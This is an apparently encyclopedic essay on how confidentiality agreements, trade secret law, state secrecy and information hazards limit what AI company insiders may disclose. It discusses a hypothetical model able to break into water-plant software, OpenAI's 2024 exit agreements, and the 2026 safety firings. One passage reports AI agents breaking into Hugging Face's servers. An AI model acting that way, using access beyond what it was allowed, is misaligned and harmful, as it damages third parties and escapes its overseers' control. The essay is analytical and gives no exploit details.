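# Confidentiality, trade secrets and information hazards as limits on what AI insiders disclose

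## What AI insiders know and the reasons they may have to keep quiet

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before releasing them to customers and keep many of the results private. Their current and former employees, contractors and officers (insiders) can therefore learn of a danger that nobody outside knows about. An insider gives a warning by telling people who could act on the danger that it exists, whether or not she shares the evidence. Contracts, trade secret law and national-security rules may forbid this, and sometimes the details would help a rival, a hostile state or a criminal. Physicists faced the same problem in 1939, and lawyers, engineers and computer security researchers have each worked out partial answers. The problem became public in AI in 2024, when current and former employees of leading companies signed an open letter claiming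 a right to warn.

In a hypothetical case, Dana tests models for an AI company. She finds that an unreleased model, working alone, can break into the control software used by many water-treatment plants in about four hours. The company promised in its published safety policy to have an outside team test for this ability before any launch, but someone has marked that test "waived" in the launch schedule. The launch is three weeks away. When Dana asks her manager about the waiver, he says the decision came from above him.

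She now knows what the model can do and what the company failed to do, and the reasons for keeping quiet apply differently to each. When she joined, she signed a contract promising to keep company information confidential. Her test relies on a training method that the company hides from its competitors. A government agency lent her team classified notes on past attacks against water systems. Her logs record the attack itself, step by step, in enough detail for a moderately skilled person to copy.

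### Four reasons for silence

Dana's contract is a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, which forbids a person to reveal an employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement, by contrast, forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. An NDA protects the employer, which can share more with its staff if it can count on them to keep the information in-house, and it covers embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. The law review note *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) gives the traditional rationale that firms have valuable proprietary information to protect. In practice, the agreements can cover much more than trade secrets, a problem that Hrdy and Seaman examine in the *Yale Law Journal*.

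The employer can release Dana from the promise, or a court can refuse to enforce it. Under American doctrine, according to Duquesne University's *The Trump/Clifford Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2018), judges must not enforce an agreement when a public interest clearly outweighs a party's interest in enforcing it. *Hushing Contracts*, a law review article prompted by settlements that hide sexual misconduct, goes further and argues that courts should generally refuse to enforce hush agreements, especially those that organisations draw up. But a court rules only after the insider has spoken, so the insider has to risk the agreement being enforced. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* counts Christopher Wylie among the few technology whistleblowers who have taken that risk. In 2018 Wylie revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook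 profiles.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The training method fits this definition. The owner's claim is more like ownership than a promise, and it can bind people who never signed anything, such as a competitor who knowingly acquires stolen plans. The claim protects the owner's lead over its rivals, so it fails where the information gives no such lead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company loses little or nothing by publishing what its competitors already know. It is doubtful that the word "waived" in a launch schedule could be a trade secret, since a competitor could hardly build anything with it. The legal boundary is a question for California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on AI safety.

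The agency's notes fall under state secrecy. A government classifies information when it judges that release would damage national security, and then only people it has cleared may see it. Under export rules, a company also needs a licence to pass listed technology, sometimes including technical know-how, to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Both sets of rules protect the country against its enemies, and Dana's employer cannot waive either. An official with the right clearance may still hear everything. This reason for keeping quiet is weaker when secrecy mainly serves the people who keep the secrets. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's complaint that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings status, so insiders come to see publication as a threat to national security. The secrecy of the agency's notes does not extend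 to the skipped test.

The remaining reason for Dana to keep quiet is that the logs pose an information hazard, which Bostrom defines as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This reason does not depend on a contract or statute, so a stranger who found the logs on a train would also have reason to keep them off the internet. Secrecy here protects the people who drink the water, who are also the people a warning would help, so an insider cannot dismiss it as merely a company interest. A company can still cite this reason when its real motive is commercial. The reason loses its force when the details already circulate widely, when someone has fixed the flaw, or when Dana can warn people without revealing the details.

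### Bostrom's account of information hazards

Bostrom's paper catalogues the ways true information can do harm. He does not try to settle how those harms compare with the benefits of knowledge. He sorts the hazards partly by what one person passes to another, and four of these types matter to someone in Dana's position.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Dana's logs are data in this sense. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may alone be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and a demonstration that an idea works can make others more likely to try it and to succeed. An attention hazard can arise even when both the idea and the data are already public. Someone who wants to do damage must search among many methods for effective ones, and if defenders talk mostly about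 viral attacks, they make that search shorter.

A signalling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person who performs it. Bostrom's example is the serious academic who avoids a subject popular with crackpots for fear of looking like one, which leaves an important field without its ablest researchers. An employee wondering whether to talk about catastrophe in front of her colleagues may have the same fear. A company's actions can also reveal facts about it. If Dana's employer abruptly postpones the launch and starts hiring specialists in water systems, a rival can make a fair guess at what the company found.

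So a warning that omits the method may still do some harm. The sentence "an unreleased model can break into water plants unaided" contains no usable technical details, but a competent attacker would learn from it that such an attack is possible and where to look. How much this helps attackers depends on what they already believe. If many models can already find software flaws, it may help very little. Naming the make of the control software would help a good deal more.

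Concealment can also backfire. An adversary who notices somebody hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable, and Bostrom recalls that the British government's attempt to ban Peter Wright's *Spycatcher* turned what he considers a rather dull book into a bestseller. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. Sometimes, he adds, the danger comes from partial information and the solution is to provide more. He also warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. These points qualify any argument for secrecy that cites him.

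### Why a promise of silence binds, and where it stops

Even if Dana could be certain that nobody would ever sue her, her signature might still give her a reason to keep quiet. Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* summarises the case made by the philosopher Sissela Bok. Bok argues that people need control over information about themselves and need to be able to share secrets with others. She also argues that a pledge of silence gives away part of one's freedom of action and so creates an obligation, and that professional secrecy is useful to society. The first two arguments are about human beings, and a company has no private life to guard, so Dana's employer has to rest its claim on the other two.

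The argument from usefulness has some merit. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Similarly, an AI safety team may write fewer messages about its worries if it expects them to reach a newspaper.

As for the pledge, Bok's *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?* lists betrayal, or going back on one's word, with violence and deceit among the things every society has to restrain to survive. She adds a newer and less universal restraint on excessive secrecy. She does not consider secrecy wrong in itself, and a sealed will or an unpublished draft, unlike a lie, needs no justification from the outset. But secrecy that shields violence, deceit or broken promises undermines the older restraints, and it does more harm when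 the people keeping the secret hold power. In her view, silence about something one has a duty to convey is as misleading as a false statement. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (Bok, 1980) describes the whistleblower as sounding an alarm from inside the organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. Dana's employer told the public that an outside team would run the test. If it launches without comment, the public will go on believing that the team did, and Dana's silence will help sustain that belief.

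A promise of confidentiality cannot justify every silence. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic explanation in *Methods of Ethics*. A promise to do something immoral does not bind, because otherwise anyone could escape a moral duty by promising someone else to neglect it. He applied the same principle to immoral omissions, which would include wrongful silence, but saw that omissions are harder to judge. If I have promised all my spare money to an undeserving friend, I must not give it to a deserving hospital, although without the promise I perhaps should have. So only some duties give way to a promise, and Sidgwick admitted that the boundary is obscure. Much of the dispute about insiders is over whether the duty to warn is one of them. A duty to pass on a mildly interesting test result seems to give way, as the duty to give to the hospital does, but a duty to tell someone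 that a town's water supply is at risk does not seem to.

Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, rejects Sidgwick's answer but allows much the same conduct. He holds that a promise can bind a person even when she is fully justified in breaking it. Someone who must either miss a promised lunch or leave a child waiting at school may rightly miss the lunch, but the friend still has a complaint. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate Whistleblowing* calls what remains after a justified breach "moral residue", which may create an obligation to apologise or make amends. If Sidgwick is right and the promise never covered the danger, Dana owes her employer nothing on that point. If Owens is right, she may still owe it something, and a natural way to honour that is to reveal only what the warning needs, for example by keeping the training method secret.

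To examine how serious and how near a harm must be to justify breaking a confidence, Bok used a 1983 rule of conduct for American lawyers. It let them reveal a client's planned crime only if they believed it was likely to cause imminent death or substantial bodily harm. She objected that a firm about to sell a dangerously defective car may not clearly be breaking any law, and that the car may kill unknown people at some indefinite time. Dana's case raises the same problems. Nobody has attacked a water plant yet, and nobody can name a victim. As Bommasani and colleagues note, a company that releases a model against its own safety protocol may break no existing law. If Dana could speak only about an imminent crime, she would have to keep quiet until her warning was useless.

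### The case for keeping the promise anyway

Dana took the job voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ordinary view that we do not have to make promises but must keep the ones we make. An AI company's safety staff know when they sign that they will see alarming things, because their job is to find them. They get access only by accepting a duty of silence, so on this view an employee who leaks has obtained that access under false pretences. Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* reports similar advice. Anyone who wants to leak information that is clearly meant to stay protected must meet a demanding test, and must also ask whether she has a specific obligation to protect it.

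One reply is that this kind of consent is less binding than it seems. Prindle Institute's *Sworn to Secrecy* argues that nearly all confidentiality agreements may be coercive, because people need work to live, and that a promise binds only with some degree of informed consent. The charge of coercion seems weak for an engineer with several well-paid offers, but the point about informed consent is stronger. Dana agreed to protect secrets in general, and she could not have known on her first day that this would be one of them. Another reply is the philosopher Ronald Duska's, which an Oxford University Press textbook summary contrasts with Bok's position. He holds that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to, so whistleblowing involves no real moral conflict. That may answer the objection from loyalty, but it doesn't remove the promise, because a person can make a promise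 to a company without being loyal to it.

The better objection is that Dana sees only part of what the company does. "Waived" may mean that another team ran a stricter test, that the company will ship the model with this ability blocked, or that a government agency did the work under classification and her manager could not tell her. Bok concedes that lawyers, similarly, often only suspect abuse and cannot establish the facts. An insider who is wrong can needlessly damage a company and its staff, and make the next warning harder to believe.

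Some people go further and hold that testers, executives and regulators should each do their own jobs and trust the system to produce a good result. Bok traces the idea to F. H. Bradley's essay "My Station and Its Duties" and answers that it assumes some underlying order will put things right and will always have time to do so. Neither assumption is safe when a launch could do irreversible damage. Bok's answer doesn't refute the argument from partial knowledge, but that argument doesn't justify total silence. If Dana may be missing facts, she has a reason to take her concern to someone who can find them out.

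### Whom to tell

Each of the four reasons for keeping quiet protects someone from a particular harm, so each rules out telling some people but not others. Dana's possible audiences are management, the board, a regulator, another part of government, vetted experts, the press and the public.

Management and the board already own the company's information, so neither the confidentiality agreement nor the trade secret prevents her from telling them. The classified notes might, if a director lacks clearance. Telling them is also the quickest way to learn whether "waived" has an innocent explanation. The drawback is that someone in management probably wrote "waived". A board can overrule executives, but only if the news reaches it without going through them.

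On its face, the contract forbids telling any outsider, including a regulator. The law often makes exceptions, but Bommasani and colleagues report that whistleblower protections tend to cover violations of law, and Dana may have none to report. The trade secret is a smaller obstacle. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government keeps it secure, since a regulator does not sell models. Engineers have long treated public safety as a special case. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2015) notes in an ethics column that its code expressly requires disclosure to an outside authority only when an engineer knows of a violation of the duty to put public safety, health and welfare first.

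Another part of government, such as a security agency, may be better able to handle the secret but less able to deal with the problem. Its cleared staff can read the notes and the logs together, and it can help the water plants defend themselves. But it may have no power to delay a launch, and it may want the ability for its own use.

With vetted experts, the reasons for keeping quiet conflict. The makers of the control software are best placed to remove the danger, so concern about the information hazard favours telling them in detail, early and in private. Bommasani and colleagues recommend notifying those who can repair a specific vulnerability before disclosing it more widely. But the confidentiality agreement forbids Dana from telling the software's makers, because they are outsiders. She could ask her employer for permission, and it could hardly cite the safety of the water supply as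 its reason for refusing.

All four reasons to keep quiet are strongest when the audience is the press or the public, but they don't apply equally to everything Dana knows. Publishing the logs would be indefensible while the flaw is open. Saying that the company skipped a test it had promised would teach an attacker almost nothing, and only the contract gives her a strong reason not to say so. An abstracted disclosure falls between these two. It states the existence, size and urgency of a risk but withholds the details that would let someone exploit it. Bommasani and colleagues think that general facts about a model's risks can be public without weakening security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks. But the company can deny such a warning, and the evidence that would prove Dana right is in the logs she is holding back.

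## OpenAI's 2024 disputes over what employees may say

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise more than confidentiality. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives (Piper 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*). Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

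Equity is a stake in the company that vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and at a start-up it can be worth far more than the salary. OpenAI was therefore threatening to take back pay that people had already earned, which Piper thought unusual even in Silicon Valley, where nondisclosure agreements are common.

### The exit agreements and Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. According to TIME, the refusal put about $2 million of equity at stake. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, traces what he disclosed and when. His first posts, on the forum LessWrong, explained why he had lost confidence in the company but did not mention the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment that he had refused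 to sign it and that the equity came to about 85% of his family's net worth. He added that the confidentiality agreement from his first day still applied. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would say.

Kokotajlo kept the promise of confidentiality he had made in exchange for a job and access to OpenAI's work, but he refused to promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI asked for that second promise as he was leaving, and offered in return only the vested equity he already owned. The complaint that leakers obtained access under false pretences has some force against breaking a confidentiality promise, but none against refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

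Most departing employees signed the exit agreement. Documents that Vox published on 22 May showed that some of them had seven days to decide, and that OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee declined to sign, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that it might exclude him from future share sales. Because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an open market, exclusion would have left him unable to sell his equity.

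OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X, acknowledged the provision and wrote that he had not known about it. The leaked documents make that claim harder to accept because, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman had signed some of the provisions for taking back equity. He may have signed without reading every clause, but he was still responsible for what he signed.

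Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes a staff meeting on 22 May at which Altman and two other executives answered questions about the agreements. The next day the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the old clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated one, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed critics quiet.

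Outsiders had trouble checking how far the release went. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, applies an idea from internet companies. Some of them used to state on their websites that no government had ever forced them to hand over client data. If a company received a secret order to do so, it could delete the statement without breaking the order, and attentive readers would infer what had happened. Similarly, former employees can publicly state that they are free to criticise OpenAI. Silence from others can then suggest that they are still restricted, without their breaking the restriction, although some will stay silent for other reasons.

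### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

A month before Piper's article, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a list of seven safety researchers, including Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who had left within about six months.

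Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems roughly as capable as people at most work. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and sent the document to three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the time. It still contained a link to internal slides, but the link didn't work for anyone outside the company. He said that when he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

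He also believed that an earlier memo had contributed to his firing. In it he had argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models, and he had sent it to members of the board after a security incident. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security. OpenAI has not published its own description of the shared document, so his is the only detailed account of its contents.

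If that account is right, the confidential line had little commercial value. OpenAI had announced in July 2023 that it hoped to solve the main problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years, from which a rival could estimate when the company expected such systems. But OpenAI could reasonably object to an employee deciding alone what to cut from an internal document, because he may miss something whose importance only another team would recognise. A rule requiring a second person to check documents first would be sensible even if this one was harmless. Breaking such a rule could justify a reprimand, but dismissal looks severe if colleagues were doing the same thing.

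### What the right-to-warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo was an organiser, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

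The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They said that under confidentiality agreements, employees could complain only to the companies that might be failing to act, and that whistleblower law didn't help much because no law yet covered many of these risks. The signers asked companies to commit to four principles.

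1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take such concerns to the same bodies or to the public, provided that they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
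4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle makes no exception for trade secrets and doesn't need one, since a person can criticise a company without revealing any. The third principle does make an exception. It lets an employee tell the public that she is worried and roughly why, but she has to leave out the company's methods. The signers did not explain who decides whether she has protected a secret "appropriately", and if the company decides, it can call whatever embarrasses it a trade secret.

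The fourth principle covers "risk-related confidential information", a wider class than trade secrets, and has no proviso about intellectual property. The text leaves unclear whether the third principle's proviso applies here too. If it does, an employee may reveal a skipped test but never a training method. If the omission is deliberate, the fourth principle could be meant as a last resort for cases where the secret method is itself the danger. A company lawyer would insist that the proviso applies, but an insider could still disclose most of what they need to tell the public.

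The signers accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to report to the public. This gives a company a reason to build the process, because only then can it expect staff to try it before calling a journalist. But the letter gives no way to judge whether a process is adequate or has failed, and it sets no time limit. Under the letter's principles, Dana could say at once that she distrusts her company's launch decisions. But to reveal that someone had waived the test, she would first have to use the anonymous process, if the company had one, and a committee could easily take longer than three weeks to reply.

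Both concessions protect companies. The signers did not separately discuss details that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, such as Dana's attack logs. The only limit on publishing those is the word "unnecessarily", and a careful insider would want a firmer rule. The letter also sets no threshold of severity. The risks it lists range from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and the case for breaking a confidence is much stronger for the most severe of them than for the least.

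OpenAI did not adopt the principles in its reply. According to AIWI, spokeswoman Lindsey Held agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to a new safety committee and an anonymous hotline that had opened in April. A company-run hotline may meet part of the second principle, but the signers had also asked for a route to regulators and independent experts. Daniel Ziegler, a signer who had left OpenAI in 2021, responded that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its commitments.

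### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. An SEC rule forbids anyone to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency or to impede them, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The *Washington Post* reported that the whistleblowers alleged OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the law offers informants. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

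The complaint was narrower than the letter, whose signers had wanted a freedom that the law did not give them. The complainants argued that OpenAI had taken away a freedom that employees already had by law. The SEC has not disclosed any action. In the same month as the complaint, five senators wrote to Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley asked in August how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities.

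In September William Saunders, a signer who had spent three years at OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This was an almost purely abstracted disclosure, because Saunders told the senators what was at risk and how many people could have taken it without explaining how they could have done so.

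### Which restrictions protected secrets

The confidentiality agreement that employees signed on joining was meant to protect technical secrets such as training methods, which can be very expensive to develop but take only minutes to describe. Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy because infringement is hard to detect when rivals train their models in private. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) favour stronger protection for people who speak up, but accept that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. They warn that if a law protected too much, disgruntled employees could hand technical secrets to competitors with impunity.

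OpenAI can also defend confidentiality on security grounds. Aschenbrenner and Saunders both thought the company guarded its models too loosely, and a company that takes this concern seriously will tell fewer people how its systems work and punish those who talk about them carelessly. Employees who demand protection against foreign spies cannot consistently claim a general right to decide which internal documents to share outside the company.

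None of this supports the non-disparagement clause, which, as Bullock and Arnold point out, covered even public facts. A former employee who complained that OpenAI had broken a promise it made in a press release would have given competitors nothing. The usual defence of such clauses is that the company pays a departing employee and both sides avoid a public quarrel. That may be fair when the company offers something new, such as severance pay, but it is a poor defence here because the agreement offered people property they already owned.

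The clause that kept the agreement itself secret is even harder to defend. It prevented job applicants from finding out what OpenAI would ask of them when they left. It also misled outsiders, who may reasonably infer that nothing alarming happened when dozens of safety specialists leave a company without complaint. That inference was unreliable here because people who feared for their savings also kept quiet.

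### What the former employees revealed

In May 2024 OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism for most former staff but kept the duty of confidentiality. If the ban had been protecting secrets, some should have come out once it was lifted. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 were left. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the superalignment team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both statements are embarrassing to OpenAI, and the headcount may well be confidential, but neither would help anyone build a model.

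Kokotajlo's most specific disclosure was to the *New York Times*. He said that in 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval of a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that they had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The case closely resembles Dana's waived test, in that Kokotajlo revealed a skipped safety step without revealing how the model worked, and the company at first denied it.

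No signer appears to have published model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a training method or a usable attack. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not need the ban on criticism to protect its technology. It doesn't show that OpenAI could do without confidentiality agreements, since those still applied and may be why nothing leaked. The former employees may have had few alarming facts to report in 2024, and much of the scandal may have been about the ban itself. But that would have been difficult to know beforehand, and an insider with something worse to report would have faced the same agreement.

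In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and two other signers of the letter, filed a court brief that the old exit terms would have forbidden. They filed it in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. They argued that control by a non-profit was essential to the company's mission and that its leaders had used the non-profit structure to recruit staff.

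### Company policies and the dismissals of 2026

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, noting that it had long had one, and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognises a right to report to government agencies. AIWI, which reviewed the policy, doubts that the protection against retaliation is legally binding and finds it unclear how separate the people who handle complaints are from the executives. Bullock and Arnold similarly point out that OpenAI's 2024 apology left it and every other company legally free to propose the kind of agreement that had prompted the apology. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Grassley introduced in May 2025, would make waivers of the right to report serious dangers to the government unenforceable. Congress has not passed it, but California has since enacted its own protections in SB 53.

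Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had also used non-disparagement terms. After public discussion in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June, that it would not enforce the old ones, and that people who had signed them were free to say so. A January 2026 index of AI companies' safety practices, which AIWI cites, scored companies on whether they state that such agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0.

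Jacob Coxon's warning about AI attracted wide attention without any confidential details. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and giving up equity that would have vested two months later made him easier to believe. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His warning was about where competition was leading, so he could give it without disclosing trade secrets, but it also gave regulators no particular failure to investigate.

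Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, which renewed the argument over Aschenbrenner's document on a larger scale. In July OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the servers of the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records, with Korbak as the technical contact. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for the slowdown that over a thousand AI company employees called for that summer. She said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's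 email, and wrote that she still had access from earlier work and had not managed to get it removed.

OpenAI replied that the three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had a better case than it seems to have had against Aschenbrenner, because details of its internal systems would be useful to attackers as well as competitors.

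The law probably doesn't protect the three. Bullock wrote on X, in comments that Nolan quotes, that California protects employees who report to the government or inside the company. He knows of no law covering disclosures to private safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. His caution about a general right seems justified, since anyone can call an organisation a safety group. It is less persuasive for METR, because OpenAI had invited METR in and it looks much like the independent body with relevant expertise that the signers of the 2024 letter had in mind.

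A written list of what staff may discuss with an approved evaluator, and a named person to clear anything else, would have removed much of the uncertainty. According to the researchers' letter, as described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni, like Aschenbrenner, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to send the three researchers its specific concerns in writing.

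## California's SB 53 and the line between trade secrets and safety facts

In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, a category the company had defined itself. An employer can call almost anything confidential in a contract, but a fact is a trade secret only if it meets a narrower test that courts apply, whatever the employer calls it. The difference matters to insiders because several laws, including California's SB 53, now limit what a confidentiality agreement can forbid, and they give trade secrets more protection than other company information.

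### The legal test

Section 1839 of title 18, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade secret law, sets the federal test. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, written down or not. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, puts actual secrecy first, so protecting information that rivals already know does not make it a trade secret.

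Dana, the hypothetical tester whose company is about to launch a model that can break into water plants, works behind passwords and has signed a confidentiality agreement. Her employer could therefore easily show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. It would be harder to show that the word "waived" in the launch schedule has economic value, because courts generally look for an advantage over competitors. A company lawyer might argue that an investor could profit from the news by selling shares, but then nearly every embarrassing fact about a listed company would be a trade secret.

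Someone who reveals a trade secret without consent, knowing that she learned it under a duty of secrecy, has misappropriated it, and the owner can sue her even if she made no money. The crime of trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison, is narrower because prosecutors must show that the accused meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A person who reveals a secret as a sincere warning lacks that intent. The maximum rises to 15 years for a person who intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, and an insider who posted model weights online might struggle to deny knowing that it would.

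### Immunity for confidential reports

In 2016 Congress added an immunity for whistleblowers, section 1833(b), to the U.S. Code chapter that begins with the offence of *Economic espionage*. It protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. If they sue over retaliation, they may give it to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality contracts or refer there to a policy on reporting. If they do neither, they cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from the employee they left uninformed.

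A disclosure to a journalist doesn't qualify, because the immunity applies only if the secret stays confidential. The Ninth Circuit was similarly strict about a different whistleblower law in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing had fired two auditors for talking to a Seattle newspaper about the company's internal controls. The court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, protects only reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press.

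The words "violation of law" also exclude reports about a lawful launch, however many people the model might hurt. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests have shown that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Unless some law forbids the release, an employee who gives the government a trade secret about it has no immunity. Congress set this limit because almost any employee can describe a product as dangerous, and an immunity for every such claim would be easy to abuse. But the limit works badly for AI, because the law has hardly begun to address the industry's worst risks.

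The immunity also applies only to trade secret law. Dana's employer could still sue her for breach of contract, and the government could still prosecute her for passing on classified notes. The immunity does not excuse breaking into files she had no right to open.

### Employees who took too many documents

Courts have been much less sympathetic to whistleblowers who copied documents indiscriminately. Mary Cafasso took almost eleven gigabytes of data from the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems before suing it for allegedly cheating the government. The data included trade secrets, privileged legal messages and a patent application under a government secrecy order. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether public policy could ever excuse such a breach, but held that an employee would at least have to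 show why she reasonably needed the documents she took.

Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurer Unum, relied on the new immunity in 2016 after he took boxes of documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts ordered him to hand over the documents and refused to dismiss the company's trade secret claim, because he had not yet shown that he took them only to report wrongdoing. In 2017 a judge in San Diego let Charles Erhart, a bank auditor who had gone to federal regulators, argue that public policy excused his breach of confidentiality, but Erhart still had to justify taking the documents he took.

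So Dana would be safer giving an investigator a list of file names and dates than a copy of the shared drive. The investigator can then demand the originals. The company could delete them in the meantime, so Dana has a reason to keep the few pages that prove the central claim.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

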